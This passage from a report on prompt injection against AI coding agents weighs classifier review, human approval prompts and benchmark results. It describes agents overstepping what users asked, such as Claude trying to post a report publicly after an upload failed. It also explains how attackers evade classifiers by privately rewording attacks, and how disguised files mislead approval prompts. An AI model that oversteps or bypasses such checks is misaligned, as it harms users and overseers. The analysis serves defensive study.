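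Anthropic paid for the evaluation and published it in an announcement promoting its own product. Trajectory Labs withheld the scenarios from Anthropic, however, which makes it less likely that Anthropic trained its models or classifier on them. The designers tuned the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that does not appear in the results. It is hard to say whom this favours, because attacks tuned on one Claude model might work better on its successors than on a GPT model, but Anthropic may also have fixed the weaknesses they relied on in the meantime.

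The browser setup is a bigger problem when applying these results to programming work. Trajectory Labs gave both agents its own basic browser tools, without the safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic build into their Chrome extensions. Sol was more vulnerable in browser tasks than in tasks where tools returned text, so a developer who never lets Codex use a browser might see a rate well below 19%. Anthropic advises reading the results as measuring the models, not every safeguard in a finished product.

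OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published its article on 7 August. The 5.83% applies to the earlier version.

### How Anthropic's classifier decides

Claude Code's classifier mode, called auto mode, separately checks what the agent reads and what it does. When a tool returns a file, web page or command output, a probe scans it for text that seems intended to take control of the agent. If the probe finds any, it adds a warning, and the model then reads both the text and the warning.

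Claude Code first applies its ordinary rules to each action the model proposes. Narrow allow rules still apply, but auto mode ignores broad ones, such as a rule that permits any Python command. The classifier then reviews most remaining actions, including other shell commands, web requests, calls to external services and changes to files outside the project. It does not review file reads and edits inside the project.

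Anthropic gives the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes the agent's explanations, so a misled agent can't argue for a bad action. It also removes tool results, where planted text usually arrives. In the recipe website example, the classifier would receive the maintainer's request to fix the teaspoon bug and the proposed comment about tea, but not the stranger's issue. The omission hardly matters, because an advertisement for tea doesn't fit the maintainer's request, whoever suggested it.

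Under this arrangement, when an agent tries to cancel a job using a number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the number in a proper search or made it up.

The review has two stages. In the first, the classifier gives a yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the classifier looks at the same material again and reasons through it before deciding. The second stage is meant to avoid unnecessary interruptions. In 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while both stages together blocked 0.4%.

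After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops the run if it is unattended. This keeps an injected agent from trying variations indefinitely.

### What the classifier misses

Anthropic tested the two stages on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The classifier allowed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A request to "clean up" a proposed change, for instance, doesn't authorise overwriting its history.

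Anthropic also generated 1,000 attempts to send private data to outsiders, many of them disguised. The full classifier missed 5.7% of the attempts. Its quick first stage alone would have missed 1.8%, so Anthropic accepted some extra risk to get fewer false alarms.

Neither sample measures prompt injection very well. The 52 real actions involved no attacker. They came from an agent trying too hard to help, which is the problem Anthropic mainly tuned the classifier to catch. The data theft examples are closer to what an attacker would want, but Anthropic generated them itself.

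Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier more aggressively in a two-week pilot. It inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of those that had worked. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo retested it with attacks that Anthropic had never received. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had caught before.

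Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The total includes the attacks Anthropic had used to make its improvements, so the miss rate on new attacks may be slightly higher than 7%. But Apollo designed its attacks to find failures, and ordinary use would contain far fewer such attacks.

An injection must first get the model to propose a dangerous action before the classifier can miss it, so these miss rates are not attack success rates. The model and the classifier can also fail together, because text that makes an action seem like part of the user's task may mislead both.

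Anthropic considers a 17% miss rate a large improvement for people who had been using bypass mode, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action. It later reported that paid testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions now start in auto mode on every plan, so these rates matter to most Claude Code users.

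### Independent tests from August to November 2026

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has the most direct comparison between having a reviewer and having none. It tested six coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, all on the Chinese model GLM-5.2. The attack success rate was 29.2% with auto-approval off and 95.6% with it on. The rate rose with auto-approval in all six agents.

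When auto-approval was off, however, another model, Qwen3.8-27B, answered the permission requests instead of a person. The experiment therefore compares no review with review by a model. Zhu, Huang and colleagues' reviewer cut successful attacks by about 70%, much as Auto-review did in the Trajectory Labs tests, though the similarity is probably a coincidence because the tests were so different. With review, agents also met fewer of the tasks' legitimate requirements, 77.1% compared with 95.4% without it.

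The 95.6% is the share of possible harmful effects that occurred, not the share of runs in which something went wrong, and it comes from only two tasks, each run 10 times per agent and setting. In one task, the user asked the agent to add a retry timer to a program and carry out the project's maintenance and release steps. The project's documents mixed real steps with harmful ones, such as uploading a secret token and deleting recovery copies. Since the user had asked for the release steps, an agent had some reason to treat everything in those documents as part of the job, which probably helps explain the high rate.

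The same researchers tested other restrictions without changing the approval setting. Cutting off network access reduced attack success from 57.1% to 0.8%, but the share of legitimate requirements met fell by 24.5 percentage points, mostly because some tasks needed the network. Limiting the agent to a list of permitted commands reduced attack success by 48.1 points and the share of requirements met by only 1.5 points. The researchers tested each restriction on different tasks, so the figures don't show which works best, but a project can block many attacks without anyone approving commands.

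Two other sets of tests from October used older or smaller models in commercial agents. In *CARI* (2026), attacks succeeded 61.3% of the time against Codex with GPT-5.4-mini and 58.7% against Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5. The same attacks on the same models had succeeded 84.7% and 98.0% of the time in mini-swe-agent, a bare-bones research program, so Codex and Claude Code evidently add some protection. Success depended heavily on the attacker's goal. Attacks that collected the computer's network address always worked, while attempts to add a login key for the attacker always failed in both products.

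*AutoRedClaw* (2026) reports lower success rates for standard prompt injections, 23.3% for Codex with GPT-5.4 and 16.7% for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5. The other study found a rate of 58.7% for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, so the same product and model can look more than three times as vulnerable under one set of attacks as under another.

The user's task also affects how often at least some attacks succeed. *Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) reports 1,920 runs of Codex with GPT-5.4 in 20 real projects that the researchers had tampered with. They counted an attack as successful if a planted secret reached their test server. This happened in 45.5% of runs when the user asked the agent to run the project's tests, but in only 8.6% when the user asked for a bug fix. Rules telling the agent to be careful about security produced more warnings but did not clearly reduce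 the thefts, often because the warning came too late.

Many of these attacks succeeded without persuading the agent, because the researchers had put harmful code in files that the task would normally run. The study didn't vary the approval setting. An approval prompt would have shown a request to run the tests, which the user had just asked for. Liu and colleagues had found that the user's request made little difference in AIShellJack, where the agent read the poisoned rule file whatever the task was.

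Newer Claude models did much better in November. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026) reports 288 Claude Code runs with Opus 5.5 in which the agent never proposed an unauthorised action and always completed the task. The researchers had hoped to measure their own protective system, but it had nothing to block. They had written the attacks themselves and had not adapted them to this model.

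### Real attacks replayed on current models

Most of these tests use attacks that researchers invented. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for real ones. They found 43 in text that GitHub does not display to human readers, about one in every 3.3 million items. Their search would have missed attacks in visible text, like the one Invariant Labs demonstrated. Eleven of the 43 came from a single account that posted bait in its own repositories.

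The researchers then gave each attack to five models and recorded the actions the models requested. No approval was required, but the tools were simulated, so none of the actions ran. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, followed the hidden instructions in 8 of the 43 attacks (19%), one of them only in part. GPT-5.6 Terra and three Claude models from the 5.5 generation followed none. When the researchers removed the hidden text, no model requested the attacker's action.

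Seven of Luna's eight failures involved agents that sort new issues. Projects may well choose a small, cheap model for that job because the agent runs on every issue. A project with a tight budget could therefore have a much more vulnerable agent than the results for the best models suggest.

Claude Opus 5.5 gave no answer in 22 of the 43 runs, which stopped the attack but also left the user's task undone. In six runs it gave no answer even after the researchers had removed the attack.

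Nakibly and Babo ran each attack once per model and recorded only the model's first response, so they could not follow an attack that needed several steps. They also wrote their own short instructions for the agents instead of using the targeted projects' instructions. Their results are still the best available evidence on how current models respond to what attackers have posted on GitHub.

### Why a targeted attacker does better than a fixed test

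In July 2026, two researchers at the AI Now Institute reported that a targeted attack had succeeded against Claude Code and Codex in their classifier modes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*. The article gives no success rate. The attack worked on Sonnet 5, among other models, although all 720 of Trajectory Labs' attempts against Sonnet 5 in auto mode failed that same month.

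Both results can be correct because they measure different things. A fixed test measures the average success rate of attacks written in advance. Suppose a test has 99 attacks that always fail and one that always works. The measured success rate is 1%, but an attacker who finds the one that works will succeed every time.

Anyone can install Claude Code or Codex, try an attack privately against the agent and its classifier, reword it after each failure, and release only a version that works. In a fixed test, by contrast, a failed attack counts as a failure and nobody revises it.

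Liu and colleagues took 20 of their planted instructions and changed only the text around them or their position in the file. Between 0 and 19 of the 20 attacks succeeded, depending on the version. Wording probably also helps explain why Khan's tests on Cline's workflow succeeded and hackerbot-claw's attempts on Claude failed.

Repeated attempts also raise the success rate. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports results from a benchmark that allowed attackers up to 15 attempts. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, a single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time, and 20.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 3.1% chance, about 38% of attacks would succeed within 15. The lower result suggests that some targets were much easier than others, so extra attempts helped mainly against the easier ones.

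Attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 within 15 attempts, so repeated attempts do not work equally well against every model. They succeeded 30.4% of the time against GPT-5.6 Terra, which had followed none of the 43 real attacks from GitHub. Terra probably resisted those in large part because they were poorly made.

A targeted demonstration shows that an attack is possible, but not how likely one is. Researchers usually publish the attack that worked, and often don't say how many versions failed first. If the vendor then blocks the published version, the result no longer describes the product.

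The replayed GitHub attacks are probably the closest guide for a small project that occasionally receives a planted issue from a stranger. A company whose agents hold valuable credentials has to expect an attacker to practice on a copy of its exact setup, so even a result of 0 out of 720 offers limited reassurance.

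## What human confirmation catches and how often developers use it

Most tests of injected agents don't include a person who might refuse the harmful command. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Code would start in classifier mode by default and published a study of how people answer approval prompts, along with figures on how developers use them.

### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

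A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

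The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 that the tester had approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining numbers follow from the totals:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding these testers as a second check behind the classifier would have stopped only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands it allowed, about 5%. That is well below the testers' overall refusal rate, which suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to recognise. But the testers had to answer a long run of prompts, and someone who saw only a few might read them more carefully.

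Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, though some of it could also come from people who click quickly, if they get through more prompts. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers reached 50 prompts or how the organisers chose when to make the swap. Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even near the start.

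### Would developers do better on their own projects?

Developers working on their own projects might well catch more malicious commands than the testers did. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and any who realised the environment was artificial could reasonably have approved anything. They also didn't know the project, so they had less idea of which commands were normal for it.

Other features of the study probably made the testers' job easier. People who know they are being watched tend to take more care. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas an attacker would try to make a command look like part of the task, as Khan did in his tests on Cline's workflow. The organisers planted a command directly in the prompt rather than injecting an agent, so the study is better evidence of whether people notice an alarming command than of whether they would see through a plausible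 one.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to want this result, since it was removing approval prompts for most users by default. Its article omits the vendor's name, the list of commands, and the number of harmless commands the testers refused. The 89% is roughly in line, though, with the 83% that the classifier caught in Anthropic's small sample of real overreaching actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves during high-stakes changes to production systems, which only makes sense if a person can do much better than 13.6% in those cases.

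People did much better in a smaller study. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far.

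Approval varied widely by action. Most people (88%) approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which they may have welcomed. About a third approved reading private messages, and a fifth approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling. Excluding the airport call raises the share of actions blocked to about 68%.

Several differences could explain the gap between Yan's participants and Anthropic's testers. Yan described each action in plain language, including the money or data involved, while the testers had to interpret a command. Yan's participants met an unwanted action in more than a third of their prompts, so they had reason to stay alert. They also answered only 18 prompts in a session of about 11 minutes. Neither study involved real accounts.

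Yan also tested whether people take more care when an assistant asks them less often. In one group, a model approved 8 of the 18 actions and passed the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 unwanted ones. That group blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions, no better than the people who had answered all 18 prompts. Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about, and blocked only about 40% overall. Fewer prompts didn't help in this short test, but they may still help over a long working day.

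### What developers say about their own reviewing

Surveys of working developers can show which actions they review least closely, but not how often their review catches an attack. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents about how often they approved seven types of action without close review. For reading passwords and other sensitive files, 21% answered "often" or "very often". The highest share, 36%, was for access to the internet, outside services or connected tools, which is also the usual route for stolen data.

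Overall, 64% often approved at least one of the seven types without close review. A single type was enough to count, so the figure sounds worse than it is.

Developers who carefully read the agent's code were not clearly more careful about its actions. Among them, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. The share was 70% among people who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice, and 43% among people who hadn't. Heavy users probably hear of more incidents and see more prompts, but a similar gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

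For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 107 others about permissions. In the survey, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default (people could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. That fits the drop among Anthropic's testers, although it concerns months of use rather than a single session.

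About 77% of these practitioners also say they check a request more carefully if it would write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% say they do so if it is unexpected. If so, a developer could approve nearly everything and still catch a deletion triggered by planted text. Almost all (98%) are more comfortable granting read-only access. That makes sense as a way of avoiding accidents, but an agent with read-only access can still pick up planted text.

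Both surveys used volunteers and relied on their own accounts, and people tend to overrate their care. The 48% is probably too high.

### What a 97% approval rate does and doesn't show

Anthropic's records avoid the problem of self-reporting because they count what Claude Code users actually did:

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approve | 97% |
| Plans that users reject | 39% |
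| Interactive sessions that start in bypass mode | 25% |
| Users who have used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
| Active terminal users who have created a shell allow rule (June 2026) | 49.5% |

An earlier Anthropic post gave the approval rate as 93%. Anthropic doesn't explain why the newer figure differs, but the users, the models or its way of counting could have changed. It interprets the newer figure as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

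Developers may be approving prompts without reading them, but the approval rate alone can't show it. Suppose the maintainer of a recipe website sees 100 prompts in a week, and 99 of them are for things she wants, such as running the tests. Her approval rate is 99% if she reads every prompt and refuses the bad one, and 100% if she approves everything without reading. To tell the two apart, Anthropic would need to know how many of the prompts deserved a refusal.

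*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves around 99% of the requests it reviews. These requests should be riskier than average, since they would take Codex outside its sandbox, and boredom can't explain the approvals because the reviewer is automated. A high approval rate therefore doesn't by itself show that a reviewer is inattentive.

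The 3% of prompts that users refuse are just as hard to interpret. A developer may refuse a command because it is dangerous, because the agent has misunderstood the task, or because it has chosen a clumsy method. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% stepped in because an agent had misunderstood or was heading in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

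The 39% rejection rate for plans is more informative. A plan is the agent's outline of what it intends to do, which the user can approve before work begins. Users clearly read plans and object to them. However, developers often reject a plan because they prefer another design, and a plan contains much more to disagree with than a request to list a folder. The comparison fits Anthropic's view that people skim command prompts, but doesn't prove it. The tester study is better evidence because its organisers knew which command the testers should have refused.

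### How many developers have turned prompts off

Many developers never see approval prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, which skips them. Some of these sessions may run on isolated machines, where Anthropic considers bypass mode acceptable. The figure is a share of sessions, not developers, so heavy users affect it more.

The 62% figure needs more caution because it includes anyone who has ever used bypass mode or saved a single "don't ask again" answer for a shell command. Someone who once allowed an agent to run the project's tests counts the same as someone who never sees an approval prompt.

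Experienced users switch off approval more often. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an Anthropic study found that new users fully auto-approve about 20% of their sessions, rising to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. Stepping in can work well when an agent spends ten minutes on the wrong approach, but it is a poor defence against an injected command that sends off a password in under a second.

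Allow rules are harder to assess because their breadth varies. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active terminal users have created a shell rule, a share that was growing by about one percentage point a week. It also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules that are nearly as broad, such as permission to run any Python program. Anthropic's wording is unclear about whether these are shares of all active terminal users or only of those with shell rules. On the first reading, almost everyone with a shell rule has in effect allowed everything, while on the second, only about a quarter of all users have.

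Outside data favour the lower reading, though not decisively. The security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had left in public GitHub repositories:

| Allowed without asking | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Search for files, with a tool that can also start other programs | 29.0% |
| Delete files | 22.2% |
| Download or upload with a common web tool | 21.3% |
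| Publish code changes to a repository | 19.7% |
| Run any Python program | 14.5% |
| Run any program in Node.js, which runs JavaScript | 14.4% |
| Start a shell that can run anything | 2.6% |

The last three rows cover under a third of the files, even if no file appears in more than one of them. The share of developers with a broad rule should be higher, because each file belongs to one project and a developer with ten projects has ten chances to create such a rule. UpGuard's files date from January or earlier. They also may not be typical, because developers normally keep these files out of shared repositories, and those who published them may be less careful than most.

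UpGuard blames developers for putting convenience ahead of security, but developers may also approve more than they realize. According to UpGuard, the rule that Claude Code offers to save may cover a command with any arguments. A developer who accepts it may be thinking only of the web address on her screen.

Only 1.1% of the files contained a rule forbidding any action. Such rules matter more in bypass mode, where they may be the only protection left. In ordinary use, Claude Code still asks for approval before most actions that no rule covers.

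### What developers gain

In Yan's study, people who approved everything spent 142 seconds on 18 approval prompts, or about 8 seconds each. At that speed, 100 prompts would take 13 minutes. Waiting for an answer probably wastes more time, since an agent that asks a question while the developer is at lunch does nothing until she gets back. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees complained that having to click something every 10 seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. Trębacz and colleagues report that with automatic review, Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often than in manual mode.

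The only figure for output comes from Anthropic, which reports that among Team and Enterprise customers that have adopted the classifier mode, users of the mode produce about 25% more pull requests. The mode may not be the cause, because developers who already hand more work to agents, or whose tasks divide neatly into pull requests, have more reason to turn it on. Anthropic doesn't say whether it compared the same people before and after they turned it on, or adjusted for how much they used Claude Code. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure their size or value.

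The figure concerns developers who replaced approval prompts with a classifier, so it doesn't show what they would gain from bypass mode. The gain might be slightly larger because bypass mode would block nothing, or smaller if they had to repair more damage.

Anthropic's article also includes accounts from customers. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs research agents overnight and reviews their pull requests in the morning, which would be impossible if the agents stopped for approval at each command. The payroll company Gusto adopted the classifier because its engineers were tired of approval prompts and were switching to bypass mode. Since mid-May, about 10% of Gusto's sessions have included at least one blocked action. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work", but false alarms could equally explain it. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the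 classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one wrong block.

### Serious mistakes in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the damage done under manual approval and under the classifier. It used Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and only from accounts that had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded each session on how serious the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

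Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. The rate was also lower with the classifier at every other level of severity Anthropic tested.

These rates describe agents that overstepped or made mistakes, and they are not evidence about prompt injection. Anthropic does not identify any session in which planted text caused the harm. But the two problems can look alike from outside, because an agent acting on its own may do much the same thing an attacker would have it do. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and the classifier blocked it.

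Users chose their own mode, which also weakens the comparison. Anthropic advises them to review actions by hand when working on important production systems. If they follow that advice, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause serious harm. The safety systems may also have flagged the two groups for different reasons. The 6.3% doesn't measure how many harmful actions a person saw and approved, because Anthropic doesn't say how many ran under an allow rule without a prompt. The sample contains only flagged sessions, so neither figure is the risk in an ordinary session.

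Outside Anthropic, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval prompt was uninformative; a few reports involved both. Again, these are not injection cases, and they can't show how often either condition leads to trouble, since people rarely file a report when nothing goes wrong.

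### Prompts that didn't show what the user was approving

Some approval prompts gave even an attentive user too little information to judge the action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of how agents ask for permission, finds that most approval prompts in real products show only the raw command on one line. Previews of file changes and outlines of plans are more informative, but products rarely attach them to commands. This may partly explain Wu and colleagues' finding that developers who inspected changes line by line were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands, without close review.

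In July 2026, Wiz published research on misleading approval prompts. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*, a hostile project could contain a link disguised as an ordinary settings file. When the agent edited that file, it actually changed a sensitive file elsewhere on the developer's computer. In several of the tools, the prompt gave only the harmless name, so checking the file named in the request, as about 32% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents do, would have falsely reassured the developer.

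According to The Hacker News, when Wiz tested Claude Code, the model had already identified what the file really was, but the confirmation prompt didn't show it. Windsurf and Augment gave the user no chance to refuse. Windsurf changed the file before showing its accept and reject buttons, and Augment showed no prompt. Amazon, Google and Cursor had released fixes by the time Wiz published, while Augment and Windsurf had acknowledged the problem but not fixed it. GhostApproval was a demonstration, and there is no sign that anyone has used it in a real attack.

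Anthropic denied that this was a vulnerability in Claude Code. It argued that the developer had trusted the folder at the start of the session and then approved the edit, so the case fell "outside our threat model". It also said that it had added a warning about such links in early February, before it received Wiz's report.

In this July reply, Anthropic held users responsible for an edit because they had approved it. In a study published in August, it argued that users approve most things without looking. If approval is mostly a reflex, it is weak evidence that the user accepted the risk, especially when the approval prompt named the wrong file. The two positions are in tension but don't strictly contradict each other, because the first is about who is responsible and the second is about whether approval works as a safeguard.

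The prompt that asks whether to trust a folder has a similar problem. In research called TrustFall, the security company Adversa AI examined this prompt in Claude Code, Cursor, and the terminal versions of Gemini and Copilot. A project's settings could start MCP servers as soon as the developer trusted the folder, as with the Amazon Q flaw that Wiz found. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* reports that Gemini's prompt listed the servers by name, Cursor's mentioned them in general terms, and Copilot's didn't mention them. All four prompts defaulted to "yes".

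Claude Code prompted the user to confirm that they had created the project or trusted it. An earlier version of the prompt included a warning that the project could run code through MCP and an option to trust the folder with MCP turned off, but Anthropic removed that option. Anthropic rejected Adversa's report, arguing that trusting a folder means consenting to everything in it. Adversa accepts that the protection ends once the user consents, but objects that users can't tell from the prompt what they are consenting to. That objection seems right, given that the earlier prompt included this information.

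Real attackers have also used project settings against developers. According to The Hacker News, a worm called Miasma planted agent configuration files in one of Microsoft's Azure repositories in June, so that its code ran when a developer opened the project in Claude Code, Cursor or Gemini. GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in response. Like TrustFall, the attack didn't depend on manipulating the model.

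An approval prompt can also be accurate and still not help. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* describes a demonstration by Mozilla's security research group 0DIN, which used a project whose set-up instructions looked normal. When a set-up step failed, the agent followed the project's advice for fixing it and ran a command that fetched the attacker's code from elsewhere. Since that code wasn't in the project, neither the agent nor a person could have found it by reading the whole project.

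0DIN wants agents to show what a command will execute. Vendors can do this fairly easily for disguised links by finding the true destination before asking for approval, as Wiz recommends. It is much harder for a script that downloads its instructions, because an attacker can change the download after the user approves the command.

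## Working out the cost of switching confirmation off

The main cases differ in who removed the approval prompts and in whether those prompts would have helped. The third column of the table shows whether the agent would have asked for approval before doing the damage if ordinary confirmation had been on.

| Case | Who switched confirmation off | Prompt before the harm? | What else would have stopped it | Known damage |
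|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q | Attacker | Yes, in principle | A build token with fewer rights | None, according to AWS |
| Nx | Attacker | No for most of the theft; uncertain for the agent's part | Installers that insist on signed packages | Secrets of over 1,700 users; thousands of private repositories made public |
| Trivy extension | Attacker | Probably, before data left (uncertain) | Repairing the workflow that leaked the credentials | No confirmed victims |
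| Cline | Maintainers | Yes, but nobody was there to answer | No shell, no shared cache, or revoking the right token | About 4,000 downloads of an unauthorised release |
| GitHub issue demonstration | Unknown | Yes, several | A token for one repository | None; the researchers owned the data |
| CVE-2025-53773 (Copilot) | The injected agent | No, not before the edit that mattered | A prompt for edits to settings files | None reported |

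Amazon Q would normally have asked before deleting anything, but a developer could not have kept those confirmation prompts on because the attacker chose the launch options. AWS traces the break-in to an "inappropriately scoped" token. A narrower token would have kept the attacker's code out regardless of the agent's settings.

In the Nx attack an ordinary script took nearly all the secrets, so approval prompts had little bearing on the outcome. It is uncertain whether prompts would have stopped the agent's part, because agents often search files without asking, though some would have asked before writing the list. Nx reports that the tampered packages lacked provenance signing, a cryptographic record of where a package was built. An installer that required this record would have rejected them. The damage in the table is a minimum, since Wiz contacted more than 50 large affected organisations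 and most had not known they were affected.

The conclusion about Trivy depends on the default settings of five agents. By default, most would probably have asked before sending a report anywhere, and the run would have stalled because there was no visible window to ask in. According to Robert, the workflow that exposed the credentials had been in place since October 2025, so there were months to fix it.

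The verdict on Cline assumes that the attacker got in through the issue agent, which is still only an inference. The extent of the damage is better established, because Rizwan reports that Cline checked every release since the workflow began and found no other unauthorised version.

The GitHub demonstration is the strongest argument for confirmation, though nobody knows whether a user would have refused approval. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner report that many off-the-shelf injection detectors missed the attack, so the narrowly scoped token is the more dependable remedy.

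With the Copilot flaw, confirmation was on and simply did not cover the edit that turned it off.

None of the six incidents is a known case of a developer choosing bypass mode and then losing something to a prompt injection. Such cases may well exist, because a developer might never notice that their agent had leaked a password. But we can't use the published incidents to estimate how much harm that choice causes.

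### A formula for the extra loss

Without a reviewer, the expected loss from prompt injection is the number of sessions, times the chance that a session meets an attack, times the chance that the agent obeys, times the loss when an attack succeeds. A reviewer with catch rate *c* lets through only the fraction 1 − *c* of those successes. Subtracting one loss from the other gives the cost of removing the reviewer:

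extra expected loss = sessions × chance of meeting an attack × chance the agent obeys × catch rate × loss per success

These terms are not equally well known:

- Sessions are the agent runs over whatever period the developer cares about. A developer or company can count its own.
- The chance of meeting an attack is the probability that the agent reads planted text in a given session. It has no good public estimate.
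- The chance that the agent obeys is the probability that it attempts the attacker's action after reading the text. In the Trajectory Labs tests this was 0.09% on average for three Claude models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol, both in bypass mode.
- The catch rate is the share of those attempted actions that the reviewer blocks. Anthropic measured it on planted dangerous commands: 13.6% for its testers overall, 5% for testers late in a session and 89% for its classifier.
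- Loss per success is everything the attack costs, including losses to other people. Nobody has measured it in general, and it varies enormously with what the agent can reach.

Neither of two published numbers gives the chance of meeting an attack. Nakibly and Babo's search found about one hidden injection in every 3.3 million GitHub items, which is a rate per item, not per session. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025) lists an EPSS score of about 2.6% for the Copilot flaw. EPSS is a statistical forecast of whether anyone, anywhere, will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, so it can't be converted into a risk for one developer.

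The catch rate also depends on what share of harmful actions trigger a confirmation prompt. If half of them don't, a person who would refuse 90% of the harmful actions she sees catches only 45% of the total.

### The ratios

Dividing the two losses instead of subtracting them removes most of the unknowns. The number of sessions, the chance of an attack, the chance that the agent obeys and the loss per successful attack all cancel. This leaves 1/(1 − *c*), the factor by which successful attacks multiply when confirmation is switched off.

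| Reviewer removed | Catch rate | Successful attacks multiply by | Extra successes per 1,000 attacks on an agent that obeys 19% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 1.05 | 10 |
| Average tester | 13.6% | 1.16 | 26 |
| Claude Code's classifier | 89% | 9 | 169 |
| Careful reader (hypothetical) | 90% | 10 | 171 |

Someone who reviews like the late-session testers therefore gives up very little by switching prompts off, while a careful reader gives up a lot.

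The last column depends on the model. If an agent obeys only 0.09% of attacks, about one in 1,000 would succeed with no reviewer, so even the careful reader would prevent less than one. The two obedience rates differ by a factor of about 200, a far larger reduction than any reviewer in the table achieves. That difference was measured on one set of fixed attacks, though, and attackers who tailor their text would probably narrow it.

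The same arithmetic applies to replacing one reviewer with another. Switching from an average tester to the classifier cuts successful attacks to about an eighth, by reducing the share that gets through from 86.4% to 11%. The careful reader who makes the same switch sees about 10% more successful attacks. If the classifier missed attacks as often as it missed real cases of overreach (17%), she would see 70% more. This is why Anthropic could describe the same product as a gain for some users and possibly a loss for others.

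### Does a catch rate for planted commands carry over?

The ratios in the table rest on the assumption that reviewers catch an injected agent's commands as often as they caught the commands Anthropic's organisers planted. The true rate could be lower, because text that persuades the agent may also persuade the reviewer, or higher for developers who know their own projects.

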